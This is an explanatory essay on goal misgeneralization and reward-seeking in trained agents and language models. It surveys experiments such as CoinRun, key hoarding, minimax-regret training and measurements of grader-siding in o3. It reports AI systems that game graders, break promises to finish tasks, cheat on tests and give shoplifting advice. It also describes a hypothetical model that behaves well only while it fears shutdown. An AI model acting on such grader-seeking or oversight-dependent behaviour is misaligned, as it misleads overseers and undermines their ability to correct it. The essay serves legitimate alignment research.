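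Several developers have built this check into their harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Retrodict harness, which makes a model show that its proposed rules reproduce the recorded history before it takes another action. In ka59, that might have exposed the teleporting theory if any of the 37 recorded actions contradicted it. Otherwise, the model would still have needed a new experiment.

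Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, their harness scored about 99% on the public games, when the official record on the private games was 7.8%. But the public games are easier, and the researchers used a stronger model to rerun the games on which the first model scored below 80, keeping the better result.

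These results make it plausible that exact, testable rules accounted for much of the improvement. Such rules were not enough by themselves, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% when it couldn't keep its reasoning between moves and had to reconstruct its theory on every turn.

### Compared with whom?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% standard for each level is roughly the median performance of the testers who finished it, which leaves out those who gave up. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, so the best models now play these games more efficiently than most people.

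People bring a lot of knowledge to an unfamiliar game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues altered the graphics of a simple game to hide different kinds of familiar visual cues. Some of these changes raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. Knowing what a ladder or a key is for helps, but the study found that more general assumptions were critical, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

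ARC-AGI-3 games have no ladders or keys, and no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". By design, they include persistent objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that seem to act with a purpose. People therefore can't use much of what they know about particular games, but they can still use the general assumptions that Dubey and colleagues found so important.

The models receive each grid as text. A person who had to read 4,096 colour codes instead of looking at a picture would probably struggle to make out the objects and do much worse. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the format is not what held the models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games in this format with a suitable harness. That shows the format is workable, but it may still lower a model's performance.

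The human tests also determined which aims are in the benchmark. The foundation sent a game back to its developer when too few people could finish it, often because the mechanics were unclear. Each remaining game has an aim that one person devised and at least two strangers could guess. A model trained on a lot of human writing may be well prepared for such aims, even in games it has never seen.

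### Finding the aim and wanting it

Full knowledge of the empty T-maze gives an agent no reason to prefer either end. A model that understands an ARC-AGI-3 game does start pursuing something in it, because the prompt instructs it to win. The end of a level is an event in the game, and a model can learn what causes it in the same way as it learns what a key does, so the aim becomes part of its world model. If the prompt asked for the longest possible game, the same knowledge would help the model to avoid finishing.

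The human players also had an external reason to solve the games, since the foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a session and another $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed, abandoning hard games to try as many easy ones as possible. The foundation thought these players had misread the incentive and excluded their sessions, but they may have understood it and cared more about the $5 than about the games. Either way, they knew they were supposed to solve each game and did not adopt that as their own aim.

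A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a model can identify what a designer counts as success, but weak evidence about what the model would pursue if left to itself. The Claude agents on the island are better evidence of that, because the island had towers and juggling but no levels to finish. A version of ARC-AGI-3 without the sentence about winning could also help. A model that still advanced through the levels might be following a habit from its training, as GPT-OSS-20B may have been when it picked up keys that opened nothing. The experimenter could then change the rules halfway, so that completing the picture in cd82 no longer ended the level. A model that wanted to advance would look for what now ended the level, while one that had come to want the picture would keep painting.

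## Why can a correct reward still produce the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if pursuing that goal earns full reward throughout training. Nothing in training then corrects the goal, and the agent may still pursue it later, when it earns no reward. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in situations unlike those in training (out of distribution) but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of the game ka59 with a false theory of how the game worked, because that level could be won without the true one.

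### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else is worth anything. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall. Two goals therefore earned the same reward:

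| Goal | Reward in every training level | Reward when the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 10 | 0, unless the agent runs into the coin by accident |

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since the agents would have received a reward of 10 for getting the coin anywhere. But they had never trained on a level where heading for the far end was a mistake.

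The agents may still have been slightly drawn to the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score.

### Is the reward, the skill or the goal at fault?

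We can tell a misgeneralized goal from two other failures by scoring the agent's new behaviour with the original reward. An agent that exploits a mistaken reward scores well while doing something its designer dislikes. This would have been the failure in CoinRun if the game had rewarded distance covered and the agent had run past the coin. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly but is clearly steering towards something. An agent that has lost its competence in the new situation also scores badly, but it steers towards nothing in particular and may get stuck behind the first crate.

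Langosco and colleagues made "clearly steering" precise in a small grid world by calculating how likely it was that a path came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a fixed rule that reacts only to the square in front. The probability was above 99.9% for paths they constructed to lead efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds.

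Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning. This excludes an agent that runs past a coin only because it can't jump high enough to reach it.

Whether an agent has misgeneralized its goal also depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this choice is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines but a success if the designer wanted yellow things.

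### Too many keys

An agent can learn a wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent collected keys to open chests but received a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

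Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where agents get a reward of 1 for an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster, and where a shield destroys the monster that hits it. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In runs of 200 steps, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents that had trained on long runs, because they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. They had been rewarded many times for apples and never for shields, so their experience contained the information that shields were only a means. Training on runs of 100 steps fixed the problem.

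A single training run can produce two different wrong goals. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

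### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found their most striking example in an agent built for other research. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from run to run. It gained reward for visiting the right sphere and lost some for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, incurred repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

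The agent could see these penalties, since its observations included its latest reward. But its training was over, so a penalty no longer changed its policy. The partner had always been right before, so the agent had probably never needed to learn to stop following when penalized. This supports Turner's view that a reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal, because an agent that wanted the reward itself would have had good reason to try another order. However, training also required the network to predict where the partner was, which may have made the partner unusually prominent to the agent.

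Turning the agent's view upside down made it lose competence and get stuck near the top of the map. Agents that do nothing usually score about zero in this world, so the failure in which the agent stayed competent lowered the score more.

An agent's own progress can also create the new situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. The reward was correct and training never stopped, but once the agent became skilled, it cleared almost every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers let regrowth fall to zero, the forest never recovered.

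### "What's 6?"

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, the model asked for the values of two unknown letters in an expression and then evaluated it. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after being told.

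All ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question first". The prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, but that instruction was not enough to determine which of the two the model learned.

It is harder to tell whether the reward was at fault when a model learned from many people's judgments. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have trained mostly on harmless questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless that does harm" lead to the same answers. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible case of a correct reward producing the wrong goal. They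 also note that they designed many of their examples to show this effect, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

### When two goals have the same best policies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general terms. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other objective, and S the set of conditions available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two objectives have the same optimal policies under every condition in S. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.

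The lemma's premises are that the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and that the training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally under the conditions in S. If both hold, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

The proof is short, and the robot with the lamp can illustrate it. A robot that is perfect at reaching the lamp is also perfect at reaching the food in training, because the two are always together. The method may therefore produce this robot, which will miss the food once somebody moves the lamp. (Inverse reinforcement learning has the mirror image of this problem.)

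Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if it could produce either "for all the developers know". The lemma can therefore apply even to a method that always produces food-seeking robots, if its developers don't know that it does. Because the result depends partly on what developers don't know, better knowledge of what training favours would weaken it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines to gain such knowledge. The lemma also might not apply to a method that judges an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour, because such a method need not be indifferent between two agents that behave alike. However, misgeneralization can occur even without the identical optimal policies that the lemma requires, as the shield collectors show.

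Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. "Report what is true" and "report what the engineer would conclude" then earn the same reward. The two goals differ later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the lemma implies that training may produce a model that repeats the engineer's mistake. If the training labels already contain predictable mistakes, then under some further assumptions about the environment, every fully capable agent learns to reproduce them, because doing so earns more reward.

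### Does a high score show that an agent learned the task?

Reward may be an equally poor guide to what an agent knows. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured the agent's reward and its knowledge separately. Each task is a hidden machine with a few internal states, and each symbol the machine receives moves it to its next state. The agent picks the symbol on about half the steps, and on the others it is chosen at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine finishes in an accepted state.

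In the parity task, for instance, the number of 1s has to end up even. An agent that keeps count can always win if it controls the last symbol, and otherwise it has an even chance, so the best possible success rate is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

Allchin scored each agent by its win rate as a fraction of the best win rate, so random play, which wins 50% of the time, scores 0.67. Allchin also tested whether a simple classifier could read the machine's true state from the agent's network.

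A weak training method scored no better than random play on parity, even with five times the usual training, and the classifier found almost no trace of the count. A single random symbol after the agent's move makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether the move was good. On a task that required counting in threes, the same extra training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the classifier could read the state too.

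Parity is a permutation automaton, a machine in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Differences between states are therefore never erased, so the agent can't work out the current state from the last few symbols alone. Allchin tested 153 new machines with a stronger training method and networks that could learn the states when told them directly. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others.

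An agent can earn reward through a shortcut, without tracking the state. Allchin describes this as a form of goal misgeneralization, but it was rare. Agents reached at least 85% of the best possible score on 28 machines, and on 26 of those they had learned the state. Most of the failures were agents that neither knew the state nor scored well. In these tasks, a high score was fairly good evidence that the agent had learned the state. A low score was less informative, since on one task the state was easy to read from the network but the agent managed only 41% of the best score.

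Knowing the state also wouldn't show what the agent wants, because a network that tracks parity would be just as useful to an agent that wanted an odd number of 1s. To find a wrong goal, the experimenter would also have to change which states count as success.

### Varying the right thing

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents missed it far less often. When Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent learned to find them anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in other ways, but the coin's position did not.

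The amount of variation needed differs from task to task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then began spreading the cheese over a wider area. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

Knowing what to vary in training is the harder problem. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

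### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but learns to always run to the corner. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behavior. The mouse behaves perfectly in all the other levels, so it falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. Real training also stops short of that best average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this mouse. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels and training comes within 2% of the best average, training can still produce this mouse. It will then do badly wherever the cheese is usually somewhere else.

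Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in it

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, so levels that were rare become common in training. The method is called minimax regret because the agent tries to minimize the largest regret the adversary can find. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If its regret is at most ε on every level, it also falls at most ε short of the best possible return on any mixture of those levels, including whatever it meets after training. An adversary that looked only for low returns could choose mazes where walls cut off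 the cheese, even though regret there is zero because no agent can do better.

The designer doesn't need to predict which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the guarantee assumes that training can include levels where the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behavior, that the reward is correct in those levels, and that the adversary can find them.

Experiments in three grid worlds partly supported this. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1%. The best adversary, which could edit levels and knew the true maximum return for each, succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When none did, its success depended on whether its edits could create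 such a level.

In practice the best possible return is usually unknown, so the methods estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose an agent that hoards keys earns 1.0 in a maze where 2.5 is possible, and has never earned more than 1.1 there. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary passes over a maze the agent badly needs to train on. This seems to have happened in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the keys and chests, where the adversary that edited levels using estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

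Some wrong goals would be hard for any adversary to expose. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has a different goal from the intended one but behaves well because it expects to be shut down otherwise. It would misbehave only if it believed that nobody could stop it, so the adversary would have to design a training level that tricked it into believing this, which would be harder the more the model knew.

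The problem is different for the engineer who labels code. "What is true" and "what the engineer would conclude" differ only on code that the engineer misjudges, and there the reward itself is wrong. An adversary that measured regret by the engineer's labels would find none in a model that repeated the engineer's mistakes, and would send an honest model back for more training. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep several policies that all fit its training, and ask a person to decide when they disagree. This needs no correct reward in advance, but a system that acts only when all the policies agree may ask far too often, and the person may be no better than the engineer at spotting the flaw.

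## Which of several fitting goals does an agent take up?

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reason an agent learns one and not the other must lie in how it learns or in what it learned earlier. Psychologists met a similar puzzle in the late 1960s, when Leon Kamin showed that an animal can learn little about a cue that reliably comes before an important event.

### When one cue blocks another

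Kamin first taught rats that a shock followed a noise. He then presented the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. When he later presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it. Rats trained only with the noise and light together did fear the light, although both groups had experienced the light followed by a shock equally often. The first group's earlier learning about the noise had blocked them from learning about the light.

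In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule under which animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how strongly cue i leads the animal to expect the outcome, and ΣV is the sum of these strengths over all the cues present. λ is the total that the outcome can support, αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is (its salience), and β depends on the outcome. The term in brackets is the animal's prediction error.

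Let λ be 1. After enough trials alone, the noise has a value of 1. When the light is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains nothing, however many trials follow. If both cues are new and αβ is 0.2 for each, the first error is 1 and both cues gain 0.2. The second error is 0.6 and both gain 0.12. They end up with 0.5 each. If the noise is instead three times as salient as the light, it ends up with 0.75 and the light with 0.25.

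The rule describes what an animal expects, not what it pursues. In sign-tracking, some animals pursue a cue that predicts food, while others with the same expectation do not. Whether goals block each other is therefore a separate question, and artificial agents are convenient for studying it because an experimenter controls everything they have learned.

### Mazes with one object in them

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained agents in small mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, and each move that didn't reach it earned −0.1. In a maze with a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to go to crosses, to red things or to any object.

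The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. The researchers then trained copies of each agent further on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. To see what each agent had learned, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent had 100 runs with each pair.

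Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so it could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The predicted chance that the agent prefers object A to object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the scores. An object with a lead of 400 points should win about ten times in eleven. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked out the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so a single ranking describes most of an agent's choices.

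This is good evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are anything like plans or desires. A network that responds more strongly to objects that look more like its training goal would also produce a ranking.

### Shapes, colours and first impressions

The agents mostly generalized by shape. One trained on a red cross was more inclined to pursue other crosses than other red things. Earlier work had found the same bias in the kind of image-processing network that the agents used. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Black may have had little influence partly because the maze walls were also black, and an agent has no reason to approach a wall.

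After the second stage, agents usually kept some of their attraction to the first object's features, even when the second object had neither of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents ended up more attracted to that feature, and much less attracted to the second object's new feature, than they would have been from the second stage alone. This closely resembles blocking. An agent that already likes red things will go to a red ring because it is red, so it has little to gain from learning to like rings.

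The order of training matters for the same reason. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring can end up with noticeably different preferences from one trained on the same two objects in reverse order. Agents whose training covered a larger number of distinct features also later pursued more kinds of object.

### Predicting a preference from its history

Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It ignores the maze and the agent's 4.8 million network parameters, and keeps track of only ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. In its simplest form, the value v of an object is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent reaches a lone object is then

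P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the probability of reaching each one is its eᵛ divided by the sum of both eᵛ values and 1, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers in small steps to increase

J = P + τh(P)

The first term is the agent's success rate. The second is a bonus for staying somewhat unpredictable. Here h(P) is the entropy, which is largest when P is one half, and τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, the value would keep growing forever. Each of the object's two numbers changes in proportion to

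(1 − τv) × P(1 − P)

The first factor falls to zero as v approaches 1/τ, so it has the same function as the prediction error in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. When a second stage begins, the simulation continues from the values at the end of the first.

Suppose all the numbers start at zero and τ is 0.5, so training stops when an object's value reaches 2. Training on a red cross raises both red and cross to 1. If a red ring comes next, it already has a value of 1 because it is red, and training divides the remaining 1 equally between red and ring.

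| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red ring | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ring gets half as much value after a red cross as after a black one. When offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent in the second row goes to the cross 51% of the time and to the ring 31%. The agent in the third row does the opposite, although both trained on the same two objects.

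The full model adds a table that lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. An outer loop adjusts this table, τ and a common starting value until the simulated agents choose as the real ones did. All the agents share these 57 adjustable numbers. With the fitted table and values that start at zero, shape would account for about two thirds of the object's value for an agent trained on a red cross, and about 87% for one trained on a black cross.

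To test their model, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. The mazes for these agents also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing. The model predicted choices better than several alternatives, including one based only on the last stage of training. A version fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the preferences of two-stage agents, and a version fitted only to agents trained without distractors predicted the preferences of agents trained with them. These last two results are the most impressive, because each version predicted the effects of a kind of training that was absent from the data used to fit it.

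However, an alternative model that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well as the full model. Order does have an effect, but it explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents, and what happened in an agent's history matters more than the order in which it happened.

The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't describe an agent that wants red crosses but is indifferent to other crosses and other red things. Some theories of animal conditioning treat such a combination as a separate cue. A variant of the model with combinations did worse here, but it also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding combinations. All the agents had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, with one training run for each sequence of objects. Language models go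 through many more training stages, on goals that don't divide neatly into a colour and a shape.

### One goal, or several that take turns?

An agent that chooses the cross in 70 runs out of 100 might be choosing at random each time, with a bias towards crosses. It might instead be following a rule, such as going to the cross whenever there is a wall to its left. The Elo score would be the same in both cases, because it averages over 100 different mazes.

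In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) used a simple environment in which they could explicitly tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose a particular goal. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act like an instruction and switch the agent from one goal to another. They call this implicit goal conditioning.

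An agent may not take up a single goal, but switch between goals depending on some feature of its environment. Such an agent could look safe in every test because none of the tests contained that feature. To tell a hidden switch from a random choice, an experimenter could run the agent many times in the same maze and then change one detail at a time. An agent choosing at random would keep dividing its visits in roughly the same way, while an agent with a switch would change its behavior abruptly when one of the details changed.

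### The grader as a goal

An agent might pursue something in its surroundings, such as a cross, a lamp or the right-hand end of a level. An agent that understands something about its own training could instead pursue whatever its grader, the process that scores its work, will reward. Moving the lamp or the food in the robot's maze doesn't show whether the robot has learned to "go to the food" or to "do whatever earns the reward", because the reward moves with the food.

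*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As Turner argued, a model can earn plenty of reward without doing this. The definition covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding being modified. The paper's method doesn't distinguish between the two.

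In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believe about their grader and measured how much their behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may suspect a test, so they trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides, that presented a certain preference as a known fact. The preferences concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".

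Their first attempts failed in an interesting way. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and started using comprehensions. A model that adopts the grader's preference may likewise be assuming that users share it. To rule this out, the researchers made the two authorities disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

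ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a rate is close to 0 or 1 and has little room to change. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3, in versions saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later versions were just more responsive to documents in general.

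In a test of honesty, the model had made a supervisor a promise that it could keep only by leaving its task unfinished. The figures show how often it broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

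The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks barely changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. In that condition the documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished, so the model kept its promise against the leadership's wishes. A reward-seeker can be honest, but its honesty depends on what it believes about the grader.

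Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to graders in general. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training.

It isn't clear how common the effect is. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a single model, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking. Whether it does may depend on the amount or kind of training.

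Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between environments that were easy to cheat in and those that were not. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Fable 5 was apparently using what it knew about the grader to earn some of its reward.

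Even an agent that pursues whatever earns reward could have one of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks reward over the whole training episode from one that seeks the return credited to each individual action, and argues that there is no special reason to think the familiar reward-seeker is the most likely of these types. Training rewards all of them in much the same way, so a developer who established that a model cared about its grader would still not know exactly which goal it had.

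### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

A grader doesn't have to reward thinking about graders for that habit to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If s is the amount of the trait in each answer that a model might give, and w is the factor by which one step of training multiplies that answer's probability, then

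change in average trait = Cov(w, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader checks, and these answers score slightly better. Training multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises from 50% to 55%.

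The paper illustrates this with a simple simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Rewards depended only on a hidden quality of each action, not on a second trait that correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

The equation also helps explain why early goals persist. If every answer already earns full reward, no answer becomes more likely at the expense of another, and the covariance is zero. Training then doesn't tend to remove a trait, even an undesirable one. Similarly, if an agent already earns full reward by going to a red ring because it is red, training doesn't tend to change that goal.

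*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers can then address the cause of an unwanted trait and not only the trait itself.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. On each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on local skills, meaning habits that work in that particular environment. Its expected reward is

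pA + (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, A is its average reward when it does, and B is its average reward when it doesn't. If A is larger than B, increasing p increases the reward, so training pushes p upwards. But training also improves the local skills. Once B has caught up with A, the push stops.

Suppose the probability p that a model reasons about reward starts at 1 in 1,000. In a single environment, training multiplies the odds of this by 20 before the local skills catch up, so p ends at about 2%. If the model instead trains in three environments, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, the odds increase by a factor of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, and p ends at about 89%. The local skills don't benefit from the other environments, because we assume they don't transfer. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments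 also slows the learning of local skills, since each gets less practice.

In the post's simulations, which used up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at first, but the rarer it was, the more environments this took. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that reasoning about reward works better than local skills at the start and carries over between environments at least as well as they do. The model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and its author warns against taking the details seriously. An agent could instead learn a good response to every training environment without ever reasoning about reward.

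A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of doing what the user asked. If graders always rewarded exactly that, a model that follows the user's intentions would also do well in every environment, and variety in environments alone would give a reward-seeker no clear advantage.

Some evidence suggests that good traits can spread like this. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved models on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. But a reward-seeker that expected graders to favour good behaviour would also do well on such benchmarks, so a test like that of Højmark and colleagues would be needed to show why the behaviour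 generalizes.

### A remedy that helps the wrong competitor

Varied training is still the best-supported remedy for a narrow proxy, such as heading for the right-hand end of a CoinRun level instead of the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores just as well when the coin moves. Its regret stays at zero, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret won't select those with a moved coin. By eliminating narrow proxies, varied training leaves fewer competitors to reward-seeking as well as to the intended goal.

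Whether a model learns to seek reward or to do what the user wants probably depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose a programming test accepts a program that has memorized the expected answers. A model that thinks about the test can earn full reward on a problem it can't solve, unlike a model that tries to do what the user wanted. Adding many such environments would give reward-seeking an advantage that carries over to all the others. Adding environments with reliable graders should do much less harm, and blocking might even help. A model that already earns full reward by doing what people want has nothing to gain from learning to think about the grader. No experiment has compared these cases directly.

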